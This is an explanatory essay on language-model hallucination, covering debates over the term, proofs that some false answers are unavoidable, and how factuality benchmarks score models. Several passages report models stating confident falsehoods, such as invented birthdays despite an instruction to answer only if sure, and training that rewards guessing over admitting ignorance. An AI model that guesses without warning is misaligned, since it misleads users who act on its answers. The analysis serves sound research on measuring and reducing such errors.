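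The blogger Scott Alexander prefers to call hallucinations guesses. In Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, he compares a model to a student taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. The student may as well guess, and only embarrassment stops him from inventing an essay about the cotton gin, including a historian called John Smith. A model has no embarrassment, and Alexander says its training rewards correct guesses without punishing incorrect ones. He first meant to call the falsehoods lies, partly because of evidence from inside models, but friends talked him out of it, arguing that the model has no better answer to hide.

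The exam comparison is a little off for pretraining, which penalizes bad predictions. The penalty for giving the correct next token a probability of 0.01 is more than six times the penalty for giving it 0.5. The model does best by spreading probability over the possible surnames in proportion to how likely they are, and "John Smith" becomes the answer only when the software has to pick one. An exam that gives no marks for a blank is a closer match for later training or tests that mark whole answers right or wrong.

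Xu says that human standards are unfair to a machine, while Alexander says that the machine is doing something thoroughly human and that people who see a bizarre, alien failure are mistaken. But if the falsehoods are guesses, the ordinary norms for guessing apply. Guessing is fine in a multiple-choice exam, but a doctor who guesses at a dose ought to say so. Calling the model's guesses "shameless" is a complaint that they come with no such warning.

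| Term | What the fault is | Can a true answer have the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The output fails a chosen standard | Yes, if the standard is a document or the training data |
| Bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense | Indifference to truth | Yes |
| Confabulation | Plausible content fills a gap in memory | Yes, by coincidence |
| Shameless guess | A long shot, given without a warning | Yes, if the guess is lucky |
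| Factually incorrect | The statement is false | No |

Pantsar and Fabry would keep only the last row. They judge each metaphor by whether it helps people understand what it describes. A metaphor can fail because the two things are too different, because there is no workable way to match their parts, or because the thing it draws on is itself unclear. They think "hallucination" fails in all three ways. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what hallucinations are, a chatbot has no conscious perception, and producing text is a kind of action, whereas hallucinating is a kind of perceiving. "Confabulation" is just as unclear, and its memory version concerns events from a person's own life, which a chatbot doesn't have. "Soft bullshit" presupposes a speaker with an agenda. "Hard bullshit" requires an intention to mislead, and describing a program as if it had intentions doesn't give it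 any.

Some of this criticism holds a metaphor to a demanding standard, since few computing researchers are confused about whether a chatbot has perceptions. Rathkopf also finds the comparison with human perception misleading, but he keeps the word "hallucination" because he thinks trying to replace it would be futile. Pantsar and Fabry worry more about readers outside computing, who may take the metaphor literally and start to trust a chatbot as they would a person.

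Their plain alternatives, such as "inaccurate", "wrong" and "factually incorrect", openly apply the world standard without denying that mistakes are bound to happen. Pantsar and Fabry describe ChatGPT as a system designed to work most of the time, and call its mistakes "issues" because the software is running as its makers intended. However, these plain words don't identify the cause of a mistake. A developer who reads that a date in an answer was factually incorrect still has to find out whether the correct date was missing from the training data, the model garbled it, or the model faithfully copied a mistake from a source.

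## Mathematical proofs that some false answers are unavoidable

Bowen Xu argued informally that a learner has to generalize and will sometimes generalize falsely. Other researchers have tried to prove that language models must give false answers, and whether they succeeded depends on what "must" means. One group proved that any model errs in some possible world. Another proved a minimum error rate for freshly pretrained models on certain kinds of fact. The second claim is narrower but more useful to somebody asking a model about dates.

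### A truth built to defeat every model

Ziwei Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, set out to show that no model can be free of hallucination. (Ziwei Xu is a different researcher from Bowen Xu, who reaches a similar conclusion but rejects this proof.) They consider correctness in the real world too hard to define formally, so they work in a "formal world" where a ground-truth function $f$ gives the one correct output $f(s)$ for every input string $s$. A language model $h$ is also a function from strings to strings. Write $h^{[i]}$ for the model after it has trained on $i$ inputs with their correct outputs. The model hallucinates with respect to $f$ if, at every stage of training, it gets at least one input wrong:

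$$\forall i\ \exists s:\ h^{[i]}(s) \neq f(s)$$

The model only has to be computable, meaning that a computer program could produce its outputs and would always finish. Its architecture, training method and amount of data make no difference.

The proof uses diagonalization, a technique that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Imagine a table with a row for every model at every stage of training, and a column for every possible input. If the answers are numbers, the corner of the table might look like this:

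| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| A truth on which every model errs at least once | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| A truth on which every model errs endlessly | 5 | 4 | 10 |

Every model errs at least once if the truth in each column is one more than the answer on the diagonal (4, 2, 3). Model 0 is then wrong on input 0, Model 1 on input 1, and so on. Model 0 can still be right elsewhere, as it is on input 1. If the truth in each column is instead one more than the largest answer from the diagonal model and all the models above it, Model 0 is wrong on every input, Model 1 is wrong from input 1 onwards, and every model in the table errs on infinitely many inputs.

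This proof works for any collection of models that a program can list. The list can include every model whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, a condition that Ziwei Xu and colleagues say all existing language models meet. For any computable model outside the list, they construct a set of correct answers chosen so that this particular model gets some of them wrong.

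This proof starts with the models and then defines the correct answers to contradict them, which shows that no model is right in every possible world. But the year a bridge opened doesn't depend on any model's answer, so the proof gives no reason to expect an error about it. Ziwei Xu and colleagues argue that the formal world is part of the real one, and conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world. The theorem alone doesn't support that conclusion, because the real world need not contain the function constructed to contradict a given model.

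Ziwei Xu and colleagues give some concrete problems that are too hard for existing models. One is to list every string of length $n$ in a two-letter alphabet. There are $2^n$ such strings, or more than a quadrillion when $n$ is 50, so a model with a limited running time can't finish the list for large $n$. This limit has little to do with invented dates and court cases. They acknowledge that their work doesn't cover hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities. They also say that their theorem about arbitrary computable models doesn't apply when a model can consult a database or another outside source of knowledge, because it then learns about $f$ from something other than training examples.

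### Bowen Xu's three objections

Bowen Xu accepts that the theorems are valid within their framework, but thinks it is too restrictive. He first objects that it counts every kind of error as a hallucination. He reserves the word for false memorization and false generalization, which excludes errors the model makes only because the world is defined to always contradict it. This is partly a dispute about vocabulary, but it does identify what is missing from the proof, since the diagonal construction guarantees an error without using anything about how the model learned.

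He also objects that the proof needs infinitely many inputs. In practice, inputs and outputs have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many of them, and in theory a training set could contain them all. He is right, but nobody could build such a training set, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ possible inputs of 100 tokens.

His remaining objection is that many sentences can express the same correct answer, while the proof allows only one. Worse, the proof treats "I don't know" as an error whenever $f(s)$ is something else. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, replace the single answer with a set $F_0(s)$ of acceptable outputs and still prove that some truth makes every computable model err on infinitely many inputs. This strengthens the earlier result, because a single truth now makes all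 the models err. No program can always give acceptable answers under that truth, because it would itself be a model that never errs.

Abstention is more damaging to the theorem, which fails if every set $F_0(s)$ contains "I don't know", because a model that always gives this reply then never hallucinates. Ziwei Xu and colleagues grant in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates, even though their formal definition would count its refusals as errors. They add that a model can refuse any number of questions, but once it answers one from outside its training data, that answer is wrong in some formal world.

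### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Suzuki and colleagues have a more practical criticism, which is that the number of inputs on which a model errs is the wrong thing to count. What matters to users is how often they meet an error. Let $\mu$ be the probability distribution of the questions people ask, and let $S$ be a question drawn from it. The hallucination probability of a model $h$ is

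$$\mathrm{HP}_\mu(h) = \Pr\big(h(S) \notin F_0(S)\big)$$

They prove that, with enough correct training examples, a suitable training procedure can bring this probability arbitrarily close to zero. The result holds for any truth, including those that Ziwei Xu and colleagues construct.

A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the possible questions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and people ask question $i$ with probability $2^{-i}$. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly gets infinitely many wrong, but the chance that a given query is one of those is $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. Suzuki and colleagues compare this to data compression, where engineers ignore failures of very low probability even if there are many ways to fail.

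The procedure in their proof is a rote memorizer, which stores every training question up to a certain length along with its answer and returns an empty string for anything else. To be reliable, it needs training data that includes nearly all the short questions, and the number of such questions grows exponentially with length. For an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, their formula gives more than $10^{30}$ examples. They also prove that no other procedure could do much better in the worst case without assumptions about the structure of language. This matches the lesson of the No Free Lunch theorem, that a learner must exploit some regularity to beat memorization.

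Suzuki and colleagues use the memorizer, which they don't recommend, to show that a model's troublesome errors must come from its data or its algorithm, since the diagonal proof applies equally to models whose errors nobody will ever encounter. That seems right, and it means the diagonal proof explains little about the errors users complain about.

Their own guarantee rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that every training answer is acceptable, although the researchers say it would be enough if the most frequent answer to each question were. Even that weaker condition fails for the bridge that opened in 1932 but is dated 1931 in every training text. The second is that the questions the model receives in use come from the same distribution as the training questions. Bowen Xu agrees that developers can largely control hallucination under this second condition, but denies that the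 condition holds in an open world.

### Turning a generator into a classifier

Neither result gives an error rate for models that people can train. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives one for pretrained models. A revised version appeared in Nature in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang worked at OpenAI, and the fourth researcher, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech.

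They open the preprint by asking DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Kalai's birthday, and telling it to answer only if it knows. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues start from the idea that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. A model that generates only correct birthdays must give incorrect ones low probability, so its probabilities could be used to test whether a birthday is correct. If that test is often wrong, the model must also generate false statements.

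To make this exact, take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into the valid texts $V$ and the errors $E$, with $|V|$ and $|E|$ for the number of texts in each. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a text $x$ in the distribution that supplies the training data. The proof assumes ideal data with no errors, so $p(E) = 0$. Let $\hat{p}(x)$ be the probability that the trained model generates $x$. The model's error rate is the total probability it gives to errors:

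$$\text{err} = \hat{p}(E)$$

Kalai and colleagues define a yes-or-no test called Is-It-Valid. Each text in the test has a 50% chance of coming from $p$, in which case it is always valid, and a 50% chance of being an error chosen uniformly at random from $E$. The model classifies a text as valid if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|E|$ and as an error otherwise. The misclassification rate $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is how often this rule is wrong.

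One more quantity is needed. Let $T$ be the set of texts above the threshold, and let

$$\delta = |\hat{p}(T) - p(T)|$$

This is the difference between how often the model generates such texts and how often they occur in the training distribution. The theorem is then

$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies that the model generates some false output. Suppose the classifier accepts $a$ of the errors as valid. The test picks each error with probability $1/(2|E|)$, so these $a$ errors contribute $a/(2|E|)$ to the misclassification rate. The model gives each of them a probability above $1/|E|$, so it generates them with a total probability above $a/|E|$, more than twice their contribution.

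The classifier can also reject valid texts. Let $B$ be the set of texts at or below the threshold. The training distribution contains no errors, so the rejected valid texts have total probability $p(B)$ in it and add $p(B)/2$ to the misclassification rate. The model generates texts in $B$ with probability at least $p(B) - \delta$. Valid texts account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and the model gives each a probability of at most $1/|E|$. Errors therefore account for at least $p(B) - \delta - |V|/|E|$. Adding this to the false output above the threshold gives the theorem.

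With questions added, the same argument works if $|V|$ is the largest number of valid answers to any one question and $|E|$ the smallest number of wrong ones. For a birthday in a fixed format there are two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. If the misclassification rate is 0.2 and $\delta$ is 0.05, then

$$\text{err} \geq 2 \times 0.2 - \frac{2}{364} - 0.05 \approx 0.34$$

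At least 34% of the model's answers are false.

The classifier would have an error rate of 0.2 if, for example, the model knew the birthdays in 60% of questions and gave each of the 365 dates the same probability in the other 40%. Every date for the people in that 40% would have a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier would reject them all, including the true ones. It would be wrong on half of its tests about these people and on none of the others, which gives 0.2 overall. The model itself would be wrong nearly 40% of the time. In this case $\delta$ happens to be zero, and the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 39%, which is close to the model's actual rate.

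### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The bound is useful only if $\delta$ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Suppose texts above the threshold make up 70% of the training distribution but only 60% of what the model generates. Raising the probabilities of all those texts by the same factor, and lowering the rest to compensate, would reduce the training penalty. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment is not at a minimum of that penalty unless $\delta$ is zero.

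Kalai and colleagues call $\delta$ a weak measure of miscalibration, but it measures calibration to the training text, not calibration in the everyday sense. A model can be honest about which answers it is sure of and still have a large $\delta$. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false claims, but it gives that reply a probability of 1, which is above the threshold, while the training text may rarely use it. Such a model is consistent with the theorem only because its $\delta$ is large. By the same formula, a model with the misclassification rate of 0.2 from the birthday example could avoid all errors only if its $\delta$ were at least 0.39.

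The bound also covers errors not caused by missing facts. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the two words before it. For example, it might have to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Because both prompts end in "out of", the model must treat them alike, however much data it is trained on. Kalai and colleagues prove that it errs at least half the time if the two prompts are equally common.

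They see a similar fault in DeepSeek-V3, which answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when they asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The model reads text as tokens that each cover several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted one D.

### Facts that appear only once

For birthdays and other arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues replace the misclassification rate with a quantity that researchers could in principle count in the training data. They use Good-Turing estimation, a way to estimate how likely the next observation is to be something new. The method originated with Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

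Suppose a training set has 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the set. If we remove one of the 1,000 at random, there is a 20% chance that it concerns somebody missing from the remaining 999. The removed mention was a random draw like any other, so 20% is also a good estimate of the chance that the next mention will concern somebody new.

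A model can't work out a new person's birthday from other people's birthdays. If it is calibrated to its training text, it will still state a date about as often as that text does, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of all birthday facts wrong.

The percentage is a share of mentions rather than people, which matters when some people are much more famous than others. If one celebrity accounts for 900 of the 1,000 mentions and 100 other people have one each, then 99% of the people are singletons but the singleton rate is only 10%. If people ask about birthdays in the same proportions, a model that knows the celebrity's birthday will answer most questions correctly.

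In full, with $N$ training examples and a singleton rate $\text{sr}$, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $|E|$ is again 364 for birthdays. With a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the two middle terms together subtract about one percentage point, leaving about 19% before subtracting $\delta$. With a million examples they subtract more than 12 points, and the guarantee falls below 8%. The "at least 20%" figure is therefore an approximation for very large datasets.

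The proof, which appears in full in the preprint, relies on the fact that the training data contain no information about the birthdays of people who don't appear in them. Those dates can therefore be treated as if they were drawn at random after training, so no learning method could have predicted them. Kalai and colleagues also describe a method that comes very close to the minimum. It memorizes every date it has seen, and for everyone else it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random. So nobody can prove a much higher minimum for calibrated models in this setting.

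Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already connected one-off facts with hallucination in a simpler setting, without questions or abstention. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard is useful if it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that generates whole sentences like this about named people will mostly write falsehoods. Pretraining rewards good prediction, which is a different aim from generating true statements.

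The theory fits some familiar patterns. Every national capital appears many times in the training text, so the singleton rate is zero and the bound doesn't require any errors. Models do rarely get capitals wrong. The theory does predict errors about birthdays that appear only in a single obituary. References to books and articles fit less well. Authors publicize their work, so most titles should appear several times, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles. If so, the singleton result doesn't explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues also report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship between singletons, calibration and error.

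The singleton bound is also consistent with Suzuki and colleagues' result. Their memorizer needs so much data that almost no question it gets in use is new, and the singleton rate then approaches zero. But the rate may never fall that low in real text. Kalai and Vempala note that in many datasets, a roughly constant share of the people or things mentioned appear exactly once, however large the dataset grows.

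### Whether a model can simply decline

Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala warn readers against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues go further and say that it is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. They describe a system that never hallucinates. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator to give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to anything else.

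Bowen Xu objects to proposals of this kind, without naming Kalai and colleagues, that a machine which declines to answer anything outside its records has given up generalization. The database with a calculator is no substitute for a chatbot, and even its calculator handles new sums only because somebody programmed the rules. But Kalai and colleagues use it only to disprove the claim that every possible system must hallucinate, and it is enough for that.

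The disagreement is over which questions a model should decline. Bowen Xu recommends that a model say so when a problem has no solution or would take too long to compute, and he notes that people can't solve such problems either. He objects to declining where a person could infer the answer. Kalai and colleagues separate regular patterns such as spelling from arbitrary facts such as birthdays. A model that applies the rules of multiplication to new numbers and declines to guess a stranger's birthday would satisfy both views.

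The two positions differ only when an inference is useful but uncertain. For example, a model asked 1,000 questions might have memorized 600 of the answers, be able to infer another 300 with 95% reliability, and have no basis for answering the last 100, which ask for the birthdays of obscure people. It makes about 115 errors if it answers everything and 15 if it declines the birthday questions. To make no errors, it must also decline the 300 questions that require inference, losing 285 correct answers.

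So Kalai and colleagues are right that a model can avoid hallucination, and Bowen Xu is right that avoiding all of it would mean giving up too much. Neither point justifies the 100 invented birthdays. The example also assumes that the model can tell the three groups apart. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues cite related work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, which shows that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

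The two sides also draw different advice from the same kind of result. Bowen Xu wants people to tolerate hallucination to some degree, whereas Kalai and colleagues want developers to stop rewarding it. In Nature, they test scoring rules meant to do that. Their theorem bounds what pretraining produces, so it doesn't justify a finished assistant guessing a birthday when later training could have taught it to abstain.

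### Where the proofs get their truth

These proofs all explain error by how a model computes or learns, but none derives the truth from the learning process. Ziwei Xu and colleagues take $f$ as given, Suzuki and colleagues take $F_0$ as given, and Kalai and colleagues take the division between $V$ and $E$ as given. Suzuki and colleagues say that nobody will ever know $F_0$ completely. In Nature, Kalai and colleagues say that they "side-step these definitional tangles" by working with an abstract set of errors, as theorists do when they study programs that tell dogs from cats without deciding how to classify a picture of both.

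The classification bound therefore applies to more than one standard of hallucination. If $E$ contains the texts that are false about the world, the bound limits how truthful a pretrained model can be. According to the preprint, the bound also applies if a hallucination is a statement not grounded in the training data. This is because the proof assumes error-free data, and a false statement can't be grounded in texts that are all true.

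The bridge example violates that assumption if errors are judged against the world. The 1931 date in the training texts is then an error, so $p(E)$ is no longer zero and the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher with faulty data, since models also copy mistakes. The formula doesn't determine which standard to use, so errors could instead be judged against the training text. In that case, 1931 belongs in $V$ and 1932, the true date, belongs in $E$, and the mathematics proceeds as before.

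The choice of standard can nevertheless decide whether errors are unavoidable. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must hallucinate when the standard is a document the user supplied. A program that can check a summary against the article can discard summaries that fail, but it has no such way to check the birthday of a person who appears nowhere in its training data.

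## Benchmarks that check answers against the world

The proofs take the set of correct answers as given, but anyone who tests a real model has to write that set down. Researchers usually do this with a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions with a method for grading the replies. Most factuality benchmarks apply the world standard, and the correct answers come from people or from documents that people wrote. The scores are easy to misread, partly because different researchers divide the same errors by different totals and the answer keys contain mistakes.

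### Falsehoods learned from people

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception or superstition. One of them is what happens if you smash a mirror. You might cut yourself, but nothing much else happens. A model trained on enough human writing may answer that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues called this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is likely given the model's training text.

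Such an answer fails the world standard but passes the data standard, like the misprinted date of 1931 for the bridge. The mirror superstition is a less clear case, because many people have also written that it is nonsense. The training text supports both answers, so an evaluator using the data standard would have to accept either.

Lin and colleagues counted a reply as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I don't know" passed. They recorded separately whether a reply was informative. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, whereas performance usually improves with size. This may be because misconceptions are patterns in human text, which a better predictor of text would learn more thoroughly.

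Another explanation was that the odd wording of the questions confused the larger models. To check, Lin and colleagues changed a few words in each question to make ordinary trivia questions of similar form, and larger models did better than smaller ones on those. This supports the idea that the models had learned the falsehoods from people, although it doesn't trace any answer to a particular text. The questions have been public for five years, so a current model may well have trained on the answers, and TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest.

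### Short answers and what to divide by

OpenAI's SimpleQA tests simpler facts. Jason Wei and colleagues describe it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). It contains 4,326 short questions, each meant to have one undisputed answer that doesn't change over time. A grading model compares each reply with the answer key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

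Those three counts give more than one accuracy figure. When OpenAI released the test, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. But GPT-4o attempted nearly every question, while Claude declined 35% of them. Of the questions they attempted, GPT-4o got about 39% right and Claude about 44%. Someone who wants the most correct answers overall would choose GPT-4o, while someone who plans to act on every answer the model gives has some reason to prefer Claude. Jason Wei and colleagues also combined the two percentages into an F-score, their harmonic mean, which is 38.4 for GPT-4o and 35.0 for Claude.

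Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), of Google, later cut the test to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, and corrected or dropped questions with wrong or conflicting answers. The percentages are calculated as before, but over the smaller set, so scores on the two versions aren't interchangeable.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests professional knowledge rather than trivia. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. An automated system wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative publications, on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software. The models get no search tool and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

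A grading model sorts the replies into four groups. One question, for example, is how much heat a short ton of coal coke gives off, in millions of British thermal units to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain without checking a table counts as not attempted. With $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ not attempted, Jackson and colleagues report

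$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or none. The benchmark's headline score is $100(c-i)/(c+p+i+a)$, where $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partial, incorrect and missing answers. It subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model loses points for guessing wrong.

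The odd denominator explains a startling pair of figures. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting had the best accuracy of any model, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. Those can't both be shares of all questions, since they add up to more than 100%. The 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that the model failed to get right:

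$$0.86 \times (1 - 0.57) \approx 0.37$$

Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 answered about 57 correctly and 37 incorrectly, and declined or half-answered the other 6. That is still a lot of false answers from a model told to answer only when confident, but it is far fewer than the 86 in 100 that a casual reader would probably take the figure to mean.

The rate can also go up when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 30 out of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 60%. If a new version correctly answers 15 of the questions the old one declined, and otherwise responds the same way, the rate rises to 30 out of 35, or 86%.

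A low hallucination rate also doesn't mean that a model's answers are more likely to be right. At the benchmark's launch, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while the much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions wrongly and Haiku about 22%. Excluding partial answers, about 44% of GPT-5's answers were right, compared with about 42% of Haiku's. Haiku had the lower hallucination rate because it declined to answer far more often.

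### Scores in late 2026

Models have improved a lot on this benchmark. When Jackson and colleagues published it in November 2025, the best of 36 models had a headline score of 4.8, and only three scored above zero. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 43, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. The best accuracy had risen from 39% to 67%.

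Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a later version of the test, version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. This version drops the questions that had become too easy and the 600 that had been public, adds new ones, and fixes some that were ambiguous or mistaken. Most models score lower on it because the questions changed, so old and new scores aren't directly comparable.

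The October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a headline score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. If the formula is the same as in the original paper, these figures are enough to work out how Carbon and Fable differ.

Fable's headline score is its accuracy minus its share of wrong answers, so it answered $68 - 46 = 22\%$ of questions wrongly. That is 22 out of 32 failures, a hallucination rate of about 69%. For Carbon the leaderboard gives a hallucination rate of 11%. If its accuracy is $A$ percent, then

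$$A - 0.11\,(100 - A) = 54$$

which gives an accuracy of about 59%, with wrong answers on about 5% of questions.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, share of all questions | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong, share of all questions | about 5% | about 22% |
| Declined or partly answered | about 37% | about 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Headline score | 54 | 46 |

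Fable gives nine more correct answers per hundred questions than Carbon, but also about seventeen more false ones. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a false answer does. The headline score gives right and wrong answers equal and opposite weight.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, at 4%. Since Argon isn't among the top three on the headline score, its accuracy can't be much above 48%, so it must have declined or only partly answered at least about half of the questions. On the older question set, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has roughly a billion parameters. A model that small is unlikely to be the best informed on the leaderboard, and it presumably achieved its low rate by declining nearly everything it didn't know, which would have been most of the test. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a related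 weakness in their headline score. A model that refused every question would have scored 0, enough for fourth place out of 36 at launch.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A biography or a medical explanation can't be matched against a one-word key, so *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) breaks the text into atomic claims. "She was born in Leeds in 1950 and trained as an engineer" contains three claims, one each about the place, the year and the profession. Min, Krishna and colleagues asked models for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages and checked each claim against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. When human annotators did the checking, ChatGPT scored 58%, and models did worse on people who are rarely written about.

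This measures precision, which a model can easily raise by writing less. A biography of one correct sentence would score 100%. The average excludes replies in which the model declines to write a biography.

In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Jerry Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced the human checkers with a language model that can use Google Search. Their method, SAFE, works in steps:

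1. The model splits the answer into individual claims.
2. It rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, so that "it opened in 1932" names the bridge.
3. It sets aside claims that have nothing to do with the question.
4. It writes a search query, reads the results, and writes further queries if it needs more evidence.
5. It decides whether the results support the claim.

SAFE gives the verdict "not supported" both when the search results contradict a claim and when nobody has written about it online, so a claim that fails the last step may still be true. In effect, SAFE treats the searchable web as complete, much as the rule in Liu and colleagues' summarization example treats an article as complete.

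To stop very short answers from winning, Jerry Wei and colleagues added a measure of how much a model says. Let $S$ be the number of supported claims, $N$ the number of unsupported ones, and $K$ the number of supported claims that a user would want. Then

$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

with a score of zero if no claim is supported. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, of which 16 are supported, and $K$ is 32. Precision is $16/20 = 0.8$ and recall is $16/32 = 0.5$, so the score is

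$$\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 + 0.5} \approx 0.62$$

Recall normally means the share of relevant facts found, but here it only compares the number of true facts with a target. An answer with 32 true but trivial facts therefore gets full recall even if it omits the one fact the user needed.

The formula can also favour answers with many more errors. A longer answer with 60 claims, 36 of them supported, has a precision of 0.6 and full recall, so it scores 0.75. That is higher than the shorter answer's score, even though the longer answer makes 24 unsupported claims instead of 4. Somebody who wants a broad overview might accept that, but a patient reading about drug interactions shouldn't. With $K$ set to 16, the shorter answer scores 0.89 and ranks first, so researchers partly determine the ranking by their choice of $K$.

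Google DeepMind's FACTS Benchmark Suite, launched in December 2025, combines four tests. They measure how accurately models answer questions from memory, answer questions with a search tool, describe images, and write long answers based on a supplied document. The overall score is the average of the four, and Gemini 3 Pro led at launch with 68.8%.

That average mixes two of the standards in this debate. The memory and search tests compare answers with the world, but the document test compares them with the document, even if the document is wrong. If two models tie on the other two tests, one that scores 90% on memory and 50% on documents gets the same average as one that scores 50% on memory and 90% on documents. A lawyer who wants contracts summarized would find the second model far more useful, but would have to look at the separate scores to know that.

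### Mistakes in the answer key

In practice, the world standard is only as good as the record of the world that graders use. For SimpleQA, OpenAI had two trainers answer every question independently and kept the questions on which they agreed. A third trainer then answered a sample of 1,000, and 94.4% of those answers matched the key. Jason Wei and colleagues traced about half of the mismatches to faults in the questions, such as ambiguity or conflicting websites, and estimated that about 3% of the whole set was faulty.

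If 3% of a benchmark's questions are faulty, it hardly matters for a weak model. When 600 of its 1,000 answers are marked wrong, faulty questions account for at most 30 of them, or 5%. But if a much better model has only 60 answers marked wrong, faulty questions could account for up to half. Researchers therefore have to check their answer keys more carefully as models improve, which was one of the reasons for SimpleQA Verified.

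Asking several people doesn't help when they all rely on the same bad source. If every web page about the bridge takes its date from the misprinted guidebook, two honest trainers will both write 1931, and the right answer will be graded as wrong until somebody finds a better record.

Benchmark makers also rewrite or remove questions that lack one clear answer. Jackson and colleagues' system rewrote vague questions and removed those it couldn't fix. For example, it turned "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" into a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), a benchmark of 827 Arabic questions, excludes questions of opinion, ambiguous questions, and those on which reliable sources gave conflicting answers. It also excludes law entirely, because the correct answer often depends on the country, and Arab legal systems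 differ considerably.

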